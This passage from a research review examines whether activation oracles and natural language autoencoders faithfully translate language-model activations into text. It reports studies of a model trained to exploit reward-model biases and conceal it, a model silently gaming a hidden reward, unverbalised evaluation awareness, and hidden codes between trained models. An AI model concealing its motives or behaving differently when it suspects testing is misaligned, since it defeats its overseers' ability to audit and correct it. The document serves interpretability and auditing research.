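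The most damaging result is in the last row, where the target was an ordinary Llama that had learned none of the invented facts. A faithful verbaliser should therefore have scored zero, but scores for individual attributes ranged from 0.12 to 0.50. The averages were about the same as when both models had learned the facts, which suggests that the target's knowledge made little difference.

Some of these correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Each attribute in this experiment had at most ten possible values, so a verbaliser that had learned them could guess right about one time in ten. Even when it guessed, it was choosing from values that only it had learned.

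The failures in the second and third rows are harder to interpret. In the experiment where both models learned the invented facts, a linear probe on the target's activations scored only 0.18 to 0.38. A model that has just read somebody's name may not yet have retrieved their favourite drink, in which case no verbaliser could find it in the activation.

### Secrets that are missing from the text

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on information that a target model had learned through fine-tuning. They had trained the oracles only on activations from the original models. The table shows the main results.

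| Task | Oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Name a secret word | 21% | 4% for the best earlier interpretability method |
| State a hidden instruction | 59% | 52% for the best earlier interpretability method |
| Give an invented person's attributes | 14% (open models), 35% (Claude Haiku 3.5) | 5% for untrained open models |
| Identify the topic of harmful fine-tuning | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 for an existing method |

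In the secret-word task, each target gives hints about a word such as "moon" but never says it. The persona task follows Li and colleagues' design, with attributes that don't fit the names. In the last task, the oracle receives the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's on the same harmless prompt. It scores 2 if it identifies the topic, such as risky financial advice, but doesn't detect that anything is wrong with the model.

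The hidden-instruction task is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prompt contains the instruction in base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. An oracle that recovered the prompt could perhaps decode the instruction on its own.

The secret-word task doesn't have this weakness, because an oracle's general knowledge doesn't include which word is a particular target's secret. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) used twenty targets, each with a different secret word. Each oracle received activations from the end of a prompt such as "Hint me", before the target had written any hints. Without activations, an oracle's input would be identical for all twenty targets, so it could be right at most one time in twenty. With activations, four oracles, tested on 6,000 trials each, named the word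 in 22–43% of trials.

Another experiment had much higher scores, but they are harder to interpret. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle named the secret word 93% of the time when it received activations from a target's own hints. An oracle that recovered a hint such as "It orbits the Earth" could work out the word from the hint. But recovery remained strong when the target wrote controlled text with little information about the word.

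A question can supply part of the answer. For example, "What is the secret word?" implies that there is one. Verbalisers from natural language autoencoders describe activations without being asked such a question. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), verbalisers named the secret word at 14–27% of positions in fine-tuned target models that they had not been trained on.

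So verbalisers can sometimes report information that neither the input nor their own knowledge contains, but this doesn't show that any particular answer was read from the activations rather than guessed. Researchers also chose these targets to have one simple secret, which may leave an unusually clear trace. Mixing ordinary chat into the targets' training data should reduce this problem. Chat made up 90% of the data for the secret-word models that Karvonen and colleagues used, but only half for the targets that Torrielli and colleagues trained themselves, and half or none for those of Bersia and Gaintseva. An oracle asked for the secret word can also answer "moon" just by detecting that "moon" is unusually active, so the proposition that the secret word is "moon" comes partly from the question.

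### When training creates a blind spot

Bersia and Gaintseva found that oracles were worse at recovering a model's secret when they had trained on activations from a model with that secret, though we might expect the opposite. On one group of targets, these oracles recovered the secret only 35% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 94% for oracles trained on the original model.

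A linear probe could still identify the word from the failing oracle's own activations, and undoing the oracle's training in its middle layers made the word more likely again. The oracle may have failed because a concept present in every training example never helps it choose between answers, so it learns to treat the concept as background.

*Activation oracles significantly underperform* similarly reports that oracles built from models that already had an unwanted habit rarely identified that habit. This could be a serious problem in practice, because some behaviours emerge during a model's original training, and there may be no earlier version without them to build an oracle from.

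### Vague and false answers

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the publicly released oracles for Qwen3 models in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*. A longer account, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, reports that 49.4% of the answers about a model's reasoning were vague or generic. When asked to predict the results of arithmetic problems, the oracle kept answering "10" and "12", even when the true result was 138 or −8,369.

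They also compared activations from identical text in different contexts. One version of a problem gave the length and width of a swimming pool, and the other gave only its area. The researchers used activations from neutral phrases that appeared in the target's reasoning about both versions, such as "That means we only need to". A context-sensitive oracle should have responded differently to the two versions, but it gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases. It never identified the missing information.

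That test would be fairer if we knew that the target's activations represented the gap. Bauer and colleagues say that in such problems the model doesn't detect what is missing, in which case its activations held no information about the gap for the oracle to read. The same applies to the arithmetic, since the target may not have computed the result yet.

On topics that Chinese models censor, it was hard to tell whether the oracle was reading the activations or relying on its own knowledge. An ordinary copy of Qwen that read only the conversation often did as well as the oracle. The oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them, apparently because its training had loosened the censorship.

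In another test, the oracle did pick up something that the text didn't show. The researchers steered a model slightly towards talking like a pirate, and the oracle detected the steering even though a language model reading the output noticed no change.

### How much the wording matters

An oracle's results can depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions and score the answers. Bauer and colleagues tested whether the original oracle could detect flattery, in which a model changes its answer to please the user. The oracle answered "No" to almost every question and was right 50% of the time, which is chance level. But it usually gave "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct, with an AUC of 0.83. The AUC was also less sensitive than accuracy to the wording of the question.

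An oracle's answer can also depend on the order of the options. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers asked an oracle whether a model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. They gave the options in both orders and averaged the results, in case the oracle favoured whichever option came last.

In the secret-word task, Torrielli and colleagues found that nearly all the wrong answers named none of the twenty possible words. The oracles wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing, often copying a word from the question. When the researchers had the oracles score each possible word instead, accuracy rose to 53–65%, so the activations had evidently supplied more information than the written answers showed. An auditor looking for an unknown secret couldn't use this scoring method, however, because they would have no list of candidates.

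The oracles' confidence scores were a poor measure of how reliable their answers were. One oracle gave a score of 100 out of 100 almost every time, though only 22% of its answers were right. Another's scores were higher on average when its answers were wrong. Agreement between repeated answers predicted accuracy better. In a test by Bauer and colleagues, an oracle named the secret word correctly 46.6% of the time. In the 19.4% of cases where at least eight of its ten answers agreed, it was right 94.3% of the time. Agreement doesn't prove that an answer came from the activations, though, because an oracle can also repeat a guess.

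### Better oracles and newer comparisons

Bauer and colleagues improved the training in several ways. They replaced the LatentQA questions with questions about what a model would write next in its reasoning, chosen so that the preceding text alone would not reveal the answer. They also supplied activations from several layers. The average score on a collection of tests, where 0 means chance, rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The new oracles were less vague and made fewer false claims, but still made them often. Oracles trained for particular tasks could match linear probes but never clearly beat them.

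*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) compared how well several methods answer questions about the main idea and details of a text of up to 64 tokens, given a single activation from it. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average scores were 0.03 for Patchscopes, 0.12 for SelfIE, 0.42 for an activation oracle and 0.48 for a LatentQA-trained verbaliser.

Their own method reached 0.61 by first reconstructing the text and then giving it to a separate model to answer questions. This makes errors easier to trace. If a text is about an awards ceremony hosted by Carl Reiner and the final answer names someone else, we can check whether the wrong name was already in the reconstruction or was introduced by the second model. However, these questions are all about the input, so we can learn little about privileged information from the scores.

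### What a fair test requires

A fair test needs information that the target has but that neither the input nor the verbaliser contains. Each part of this needs its own check:

- **The target has it.** A probe can find the information in the activations, or changing them changes the target's behaviour accordingly.
- **The input doesn't contain it.** A model that reads only the text fails, and the verbaliser gives different answers for identical text when the target's states differ in the relevant way.
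- **The verbaliser doesn't contain it.** It fails without activations, or with activations from a model that never learned the information.

Li and colleagues suggest testing whether a verbaliser reads activations by using facts from after its training data ends, or questions that it and the target model answer differently. If the verbaliser's answer changes to match the target's when it receives the activations, the verbaliser is probably reading them.

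The secret-word task comes close to meeting these requirements, but it tests for a word rather than a proposition. In a harder version, researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on the invented fact that Maria deceived Tom, and another on the fact that Tom deceived Maria. Both copies would read the same neutral prompt, and a verbaliser built from the original model would have to say from each copy's activations who deceived whom. The verbaliser couldn't do this just by detecting "Maria", "Tom" and "deceived", and if it guessed without the activations, it would be right only half the time.

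## How much of an internal state survives translation into text and back?

To train a verbaliser on questions about activations, researchers need the correct answers, which nobody has for most activations. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) avoid this problem by scoring each description on how well a second model can reconstruct the activation from it. A description could score well without correctly stating what the activation represents, and much of the research on NLAs since their release in May 2026 has been about how often that happens.

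### Training the two models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make both halves of an NLA from copies of the target model. The verbaliser is a complete copy. Its prompt asks for a description of the activation, which takes the place of a token in the prompt, as in Patchscopes. The reconstructor is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model. It reads the description, and a learned linear map turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original. They first scale every activation to length 1, so the description doesn't have to convey its original length.

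An untrained copy writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word, so training begins with a warm start. The researchers cut off ordinary texts at random points and saved the target's activation at the last token. They then had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the four or five features of each text that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. For a history text that broke off at "the Annals of the Jos", Claude wrote that the name had to continue as "Joseon Dynasty". The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. Claude saw only the texts, so the summaries are guesses about what a model might represent.

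The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the verbaliser learns from a score instead of from examples. Each step goes as follows:

1. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation.
2. The reconstructor turns each description into a vector.
3. The verbaliser becomes more likely to write the descriptions whose vectors came closest to the original, measured by squared distance.
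4. The reconstructor adjusts its weights to come closer next time.

A penalty keeps the verbaliser's wording close to what it learned in the warm start, which helps keep the text readable. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs ended in gibberish while reconstruction kept improving.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that Chalnev independently developed nearly the same design, called cycle-consistent activation oracles. Chalnev's warm start used question-answering data and prediction of nearby words instead of Claude's guesses.

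### What the reconstruction score leaves out

For an activation h, its reconstruction ĥ and the average activation h̄, the fraction of variance explained is

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If always guessing the average activation gives a mean squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Because the errors are squared, the reconstructions' typical distance from the originals is still about √0.3 ≈ 0.55 times that of the average activation, a reduction of only about 45%.

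The warm start alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6 to 0.8 in NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps.

Between 20% and 40% of the variance is therefore missing, and we can't tell from the score whether the missing part is detail the model never uses or the information we wanted. Suppose 75% of the variance lies between topics and 25% between different texts on the same topic. A description that conveys only the topic could then reach an FVE of 0.75, but it couldn't distinguish two states on the same topic.

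Researchers tested publicly released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B on variants of a single maths problem, about how many cans of soup a dollar buys at different prices. For all three NLAs, the average activation over all the variants was closer to the true activation than the reconstruction was, so the FVE on these states was negative. This means that the reconstruction errors were larger than the differences between the activations for the variants. The text could still contain information about the price. The Gemma descriptions reflected it to some extent, though the Qwen descriptions apparently didn't.

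### Editing a description and watching the model

If a description captures something the model uses, changing the description should give us a way to change the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus 4.6 ends the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit.

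The researchers rewrote the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". Writing R for the reconstructor, they computed

Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

and added a scaled copy of Δ to the model's activation at the line break. At sufficient strength "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about a mouse "in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme at all. The same replacement did work on Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the plan.

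The subtraction cancels whatever the two descriptions have in common. This helps because the original description also contained invented quotations, including a line about painting in a white jacket. The experiment therefore provides good evidence for the rabbit but none for the rest of the text.

Adding "mouse" to a description might simply make the word "mouse" more likely. In a second experiment, which avoids this problem, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, it gave odd numbers much more often. A random vector had less effect. The researchers take this as evidence that the description captures what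 the model believes about its situation.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) offers a weaker reading, in which the steering vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers incur a penalty. This would show that the state influences the choice, but the state could represent the instructions or be a disposition towards some output, rather than being a belief. The effect was also fragile, since the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

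### Finding what a model doesn't mention

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often Opus 4.6 seemed to recognise that it was being tested. They described the activations at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response as aware if any description referred to a test. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model's output never expressed any suspicion. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations.

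The rate fell when the researchers made the tests more realistic. They also steered the model with a vector for being under evaluation. Adding the vector raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. The percentages are not estimates of how strongly the model believes anything, because the choice of 50 tokens is arbitrary. In a test that gives the model a chance to commit blackmail, the NLA detected less suspicion than the model openly expressed, apparently because the 50 tokens missed the short passage where the model expressed it.

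Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing only that the prompt is artificial, or formatted like a benchmark, would respond to all these changes in the same way. This seems right. The results show that the descriptions track some difference between tests and ordinary use, which is useful to a developer. But the proposition "I am being tested" and the attitude of belief come from the verbaliser's wording.

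Researchers can also use an NLA to find possible explanations for a model's behavior, which they then check by other means. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the foreign language well before the model switched, and often before the prompt gave any plausible reason for it. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

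In a more systematic test, AI agents audited a version of Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its creators had trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. An agent succeeded if it found that the model was acting on known reward-model biases.

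Agents with an NLA could succeed without seeing any of the model's training data. A sparse autoencoder didn't help agents, who used it to find features for individual habits, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias in general. The researchers had trained both tools on generic text, and in earlier work sparse autoencoders had helped only when their own training data included the fictional documents.

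The researchers built the NLA from the model under investigation, so the verbaliser had also learned about the Oxford study. Its descriptions may therefore have come from its own knowledge, as with the verbalisers that answer questions. This weakens the audit as evidence that the descriptions translate activations, though it matters little to an auditor, because the motive was real and the NLA revealed it. The NLA also didn't help agents find more of the model's odd habits, and the descriptions from an NLA trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models.

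In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) address a different worry, that descriptions contain nothing a reader couldn't get from the input. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blogger, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The information was in the text, since Claude Opus 4.8 could get much of it from there, but Qwen apparently encodes it without being able to report it when asked.

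### How many of the claims are true?

Many sentences in a description are about the input text, so we can check them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model split the Opus 4.6 descriptions into claims and compare each one with the text. The text supported 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of claims about people, places and other entities, and 24% of claims about specific details. Most of the false claims were related to the text's subject. For example, the description of a passage on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

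The released NLAs for smaller models do worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that the source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions, depending on the model. One text gave the real name of the singer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description included the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but they sound a little like "Grizzell", and the description is right that the text is giving someone's real name.

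These figures may overstate how much of the verbalisers' output about the state is made up. A claim that the model expects a certain word next could be true but count as unsupported because nothing in the preceding text supports it. This explanation doesn't apply to the names.

Although most claims failed the check, the descriptions were informative. Another language model that saw only the descriptions answered classification questions about the texts with 79–86% accuracy. It also picked the true continuation out of ten candidates 97–99% of the time.

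In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. We might have expected it to fall, because deleting true claims one at a time damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models, a combined index of unsupported claims and bad writing rose along with the FVE, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96.

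Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens and distrusting details, because true claims are more likely than false ones to recur. They could establish this only for claims about the input, which can be checked against the text. Claims that the model has a plan or a suspicion can't be checked this way, and we have no particular reason to think they are more accurate than the rest.

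### Training on falsehoods

An experiment in the summer of 2026 tested how much reconstruction depends on the descriptions being true. Researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in their warm start. One learned from Claude's usual summaries, and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. In the false summary of a text about arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that they came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. The percentages in the table give partial credit for partly true claims.

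| | Usual warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE when rebuilding from Claude's summaries | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second NLA scored almost the same as the first, although more than 99% of what it wrote was false. Reinforcement learning raised the first NLA's score but made its descriptions less true.

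In another run, the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. The verbaliser learned to repeat the sentence during the warm start and dropped it within the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. A sentence that is always the same takes up space and contains no information about the activation. Training therefore removes text that is useless for reconstruction, but it can keep false text that is useful. If a verbaliser always wrote "cats" for texts about dogs, the reconstructor could learn to map "cats" to the activations for dogs.

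The false summaries also contained some truth, because Claude almost always quoted the last words of the text correctly even when told to make everything up. The second NLA continued to do so. For a text that broke off partway through the word "exercise", it wrongly described a book on rehabilitation but correctly gave the final fragment as "exer".

This was a small model, trained on only 20,000 documents. The Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions are far more accurate, yet its FVE is lower, at 0.61. Comparing FVE across NLAs therefore doesn't show which one's descriptions are more accurate.

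### Why a good score doesn't require true sentences

Descriptions from the released NLA for Gemma 3 12B nearly always have three parts, which cover the kind of document, the surrounding sentence and the final token. According to *some observations about nla explanations*, deleting the first two parts barely affected reconstruction, while deleting the third made it much worse. The format comes from the warm start, because the instructions to Claude required the last feature to be about the end of the text.

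Naming the final token probably helps reconstruction so much because it narrows down the vector. An activation at the word "rhythmic", for example, is likely to have something to do with rhythm whatever the context. Activations at spaces and punctuation marks, which occur in every kind of text, are harder to reconstruct.

Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. A score between 0.6 and 0.8 could therefore come from a description that does little more than quote the text.

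A single false claim also changes the reconstruction very little. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) compared how well true and false descriptions of 40 conversations matched each activation. The right description matched the activation better than descriptions of other conversations did in all 320 comparisons. It matched better than a copy with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", only 60% of the time, where chance is 50%.

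The geometry explains why. The reconstruction typically misses the true activation by an angle of about 22°. Changing one word moves the reconstruction by about 1.6°, in a direction nearly perpendicular to the existing error. By Pythagoras' theorem, which is a good approximation at these angles, the new error is

√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06°

so the false claim costs about 0.06°, which is also what Denamganaï measured. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true cost 1.78°. The score therefore penalised a true description in new words more than a false one in the old words.

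Dingeto (2026, *Train the Model, Not the Reader*) flipped 1,517 specific claims one at a time and found that only about 2% of the flips made reconstruction of the activation noticeably worse. The true share is probably higher, since the method missed most cases of a topic known to be in the activation. Reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing but failed without the content words, so it seems to depend on the text's gist.

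Lek and colleagues show that even with a perfect reconstructor, adding correct information to a description can leave the reconstruction error unchanged. If an activation H and the guess u both have length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2H·u. Let μ be the average of all the activations that fit a description. The expected error is then 2 − 2μ·u, which is lowest when u points along μ, where it equals 2 − 2‖μ‖. The description therefore affects the lowest possible error only through μ. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The average is zero, so the error is 2. A description that correctly says "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right also average to zero, so the error is still 2 and the verbaliser gains nothing by including the word.

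Šekrst and Geld conclude more generally that reconstruction tests whether a description contains enough information to identify an activation, not whether it explains what the activation does. Similarly, a passport number identifies a person without describing them.

A hidden code would be an extreme case. The paraphrase and translation tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave little sign of one, and the small loss in reconstruction didn't grow during training. But codes did arise when Dingeto trained miniature NLAs on invented stories with known facts. In all five ordinary training runs, the NLAs developed false phrases that the reconstructor relied on. A separately trained reconstructor made little use of those phrases, which shows that they were a code specific to the two models trained together.

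### Facts that the descriptions leave out

Descriptions also omit things that the activations contain. Chalnev's system could pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 96% of the time, but it tended to keep the structure of a text and change the particulars. When Alice gave apples to Bob, the description had Sarah giving away marbles. Linear probes on the same activations beat the descriptions on all six classification tasks:

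| Property of the text | Linear probe | Text description |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Gender of the person in a biography | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| About sport or not | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Past tense or not | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Singular or plural | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Language | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The last score rose to 78.5% when the training texts included other languages. A probe has an advantage because it is trained on the same question used in the test, but the comparison still shows that the information was available. Similarly, for multiplications with two-digit answers, a probe could always recover the first digit from the activation, while the description never gave the full answer.

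A harder question is whether descriptions reveal reasoning that a model does without writing it down. Researchers gave Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B about 900 school competition problems and had them answer immediately, so any reasoning had to happen internally. They then read the NLA descriptions of the activation just before the answer. The table covers the 123 easiest problems. Each model solved 45 of them.

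| The description... | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mentions the model's answer | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| singles it out from other numbers | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| hints at a possible method | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| gives a coherent line of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

In one of the best cases, the model was finding the slope of a line through two points, and the description included the method, an intermediate value and the answer. Such cases were rare, and almost absent when the model was wrong, which is when an explanation would be most useful.

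Even the descriptions that led to good reconstructions may be guesses. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent descriptions from the problem statements alone, and the reconstructor did as well with the best of ten as with the real description. A good reconstruction therefore can't show that the steps described came from the model's own working. Guessing would also produce the pattern in the table, because it is easier to invent a plausible route to a right answer than to a wrong one. But models of this size may do little reasoning in a single pass, in which case there would be few steps to find.

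Sood, in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed*, tested whether NLA descriptions reveal if outside pressure changed a model's answer. Qwen and Gemma models answered opinion questions with and without pressure, such as a statement that most people had chosen option C. A simple classifier could identify the model's answer almost perfectly from the wording of the descriptions (an AUC of at least 0.98, where 0.5 is chance). It could also identify the direction of the pressure fairly well where this could be measured (0.81 to 0.92), but it could barely detect whether the pressure had changed the answer (0.58 to 0.60).

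A linear probe on the same Qwen activations reached 0.86 for pressure from other people's choices, so the activations contained that information. For pressure from a stated personal opinion, the probe's lead was small. When Sood added a sentence to the descriptions about whether the pressure had worked, a true sentence improved reconstruction no more than a false one. This suggests that training did not reward the verbaliser for including that information.

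Sood's experiments also cast some doubt on the usual way of grading descriptions, which is to have a language model read them. When Sood planted a particular word in every description from one group and in none from the other, the language model assigned descriptions to the correct group only 43% of the time for Qwen and 70.5% for Gemma. So when a grader finds no mention of something in the descriptions, they may still mention it.

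### Attempts to improve the descriptions

Bazzani and Mossing changed the design in three ways. Their verbaliser receives activations from 28 layers instead of one, as well as a weighted average of activations from earlier positions. The last 50 training steps also reward it for claims that a language model can verify. The new version did better on most of their tests, and more of its claims about the text were true.

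If the reward for accuracy applies throughout training, the verbaliser learns to avoid errors by being vague. For a list of music genres, the ordinary NLA's description mentioned an "indie music blog", whereas the one rewarded for accuracy throughout mentioned an "artist context with informal update elements".

Longer training didn't always help either. Every test score rose during the first 100 of 500 steps. After that, descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for a maths problem or to reveal a book's period, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training replaces information that helps reconstruction little with information that helps it more, regardless of what an auditor would want to know.

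In Lek and colleagues' Flow-NLA, the reconstructor instead receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "up" and "right", the word "horizontal" now helps because it rules out "up". On three models, this method kept much of the gain in useful information with a smaller increase in unsupported claims. The score still depends on predicting activations rather than on truth, so false wording can still earn a reward.

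Describing the difference between two models' activations may be easier than describing one model's activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted a model's activations from those of a version fine-tuned to have a secret word, and gave the difference to an NLA. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the fine-tuned models. Subtraction removes what the two models have in common, including much of the ordinary context that would otherwise fill the description.

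Dingeto instead trains the target model so that chosen facts remain easy to read from its activations. In the miniature stories, new verbalisers then stated those facts correctly almost every time. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, they did so 44–46% of the time, up from almost never. The method only works for facts chosen in advance. Probes have the same limitation, which NLAs were meant to overcome.

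Denamganaï proposes rewarding descriptions that help distinguish true accounts of an activation from similar false ones. For claims about the input, researchers can produce pairs of true and false accounts by swapping words such as "trademark" and "copyright". To do the same for claims about what a model plans or believes, they would first need accounts they knew to be true.

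## Could a model represent something that no sentence expresses?

Better training may reduce the errors that verbalisers make, but it can't help if an activation represents something that words can't express. Translation can also fail because any sentence that states the content would be too long for anyone to read, or because a short sentence would do but the model can't produce it. People who say that a model's concepts go beyond our language may mean any of these three things, and each needs different evidence.

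### Whatever can be thought can be said

In the 1970s the philosopher Jerrold Katz defended a thesis called effability, which *Words, Propositions, Reference and Meaning* states as the hypothesis that any language can express any proposition. John Searle had proposed a similar principle of expressibility in 1969, that whatever a speaker can mean, the speaker can say. Fraissler states Searle's principle more broadly, as the claim that whatever can be thought can be said. If that is true of a model's thoughts as well as ours, every proposition that a model represents can be expressed in a sentence.

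*The limits of expressibility* (Recanati, 2002) compares the two principles. Katz wanted a sentence whose meaning doesn't depend on context. A speaker who says "Thank God, he's gone" could instead identify the man as the one who just asked the stupid question about the mental and the physical. On this view, we rely on context mainly to save words. Searle was less strict, and sometimes allowed the speaker to point at the man instead. He also accepted that a language may currently lack the words for something, because its speakers can add them.

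Effability is the thesis that English can express every proposition. Nobody can refute it by stating a counterexample in English, because English would then have expressed that proposition. Hofweber (2005), in *Inexpressible Properties and Propositions*, therefore considers an indirect argument. The argument starts from the fact that ancient Greek had no expression for tasting better than Diet Pepsi. We have no reason to think that present-day English is as expressive as a language can be, so future languages will probably express things that it can't.

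Philosophers also disagree about whether existing languages can all express the same things. According to *Words, Propositions, Reference and Meaning*, every attempted counterexample to effability has failed. Enos (2022), in *Philosophy and Translatability*, finds that linguists' counterexamples severely damage Katz's exact principle about translation, though the data are hard to interpret and slightly weaker principles may survive. This dispute matters little for decoding, since a decoder can use whichever language has the words. A concept that no human language has words for would be a bigger problem.

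### More propositions than sentences

A counting argument seems to show that there are propositions that no sentence expresses. Every sentence is a finite string of symbols from a finite set, so we could list all the sentences in order of length and number them.

We can't list the real numbers in the same way. Suppose a list of all the decimals between 0 and 1 begins 0.512…, 0.317…, 0.904…. We can build a number that isn't on it by taking the first digit of the first entry, the second digit of the second, and so on, and changing each to 1, or to 2 if it is already 1. This gives 0.121…, which differs from every entry in at least one place.

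For every positive real number r, there is a proposition that a particular metal rod is longer than r metres. These propositions are all different, because for any two values of r the rod could have a length in between. There are therefore more propositions than sentences.

Hofweber discusses a version of this argument about properties, such as being larger than r, and replies that one expression can stand for many properties. "Longer than this" expresses a different property each time "this" refers to a different length. Similarly, a speaker of Ancient Greek with a can of Diet Pepsi could have said "tastes better than this" to express the property of tasting better than Diet Pepsi.

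Hofweber distinguishes three senses in which a language can express a property. In the strictest sense, some expression has to pick out the property in every context. A looser sense requires only a context that speakers of the language are actually in, so ancient Greek still could not express a property involving Diet Pepsi. The loosest sense allows any context, and the reply to the counting argument depends on this sense. Hofweber even lets the context supply objects that nobody could refer to. That is enough to defend his theory of what our talk about properties means, but it doesn't help anyone communicate, because we can't point at an arbitrary real number.

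Pointing to a vector would also bring back the trivial translations that we excluded at the start. With the vector attached, the sentence "Things are as this vector represents them" might express the right proposition, but a reader would learn nothing from it about what the vector represents.

The counting argument doesn't rule out translating a model that runs on a real computer. The model's activations can take only finitely many values, and there are more than enough strings of text to assign a different one to each value. Even if there are uncountably many propositions about the rod, the model can distinguish only finitely many of them. If no sentence adequately expresses some of its states, the reason must be something other than a shortage of sentences.

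### What a sentence leaves to its context

Context causes a more practical difficulty. If John says "I am hungry" at noon, his sentence is true in the same circumstances as "John is hungry at noon". But as Recanati explains in *Relativized propositions* (2002), a rational John who has forgotten his name could accept the first sentence and reject the second. So the two sentences express different thoughts, in the sense of "thought" that explains what people accept and do. Philosophers once commonly assumed that we could replace words such as "I" and "now" without loss, but most now reject this.

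Similarly, a model that doesn't know which model it is might represent "I am being tested" without representing that gpt-oss-120b is being tested. A third-person translation would have the right truth conditions but could mislead us about how the model will behave. We can avoid this by keeping "I" in the translation and noting which model it refers to.

Searle himself later found that even sentences without such words depend on unstated assumptions. "Cut the grass" and "cut the cake" use the same verb in its literal sense, but someone who runs a lawnmower over the cake hasn't followed the instruction. We can add that cakes should be cut with a knife, but that sentence relies on further assumptions. Recanati describes a weaker form of Searle's principle, on which we can make any one assumption explicit but never all of them at once. A translation of an activation will therefore always depend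 on some background that the reader supplies. This limit is no worse for activations than for ordinary conversation.

### Concepts without a word

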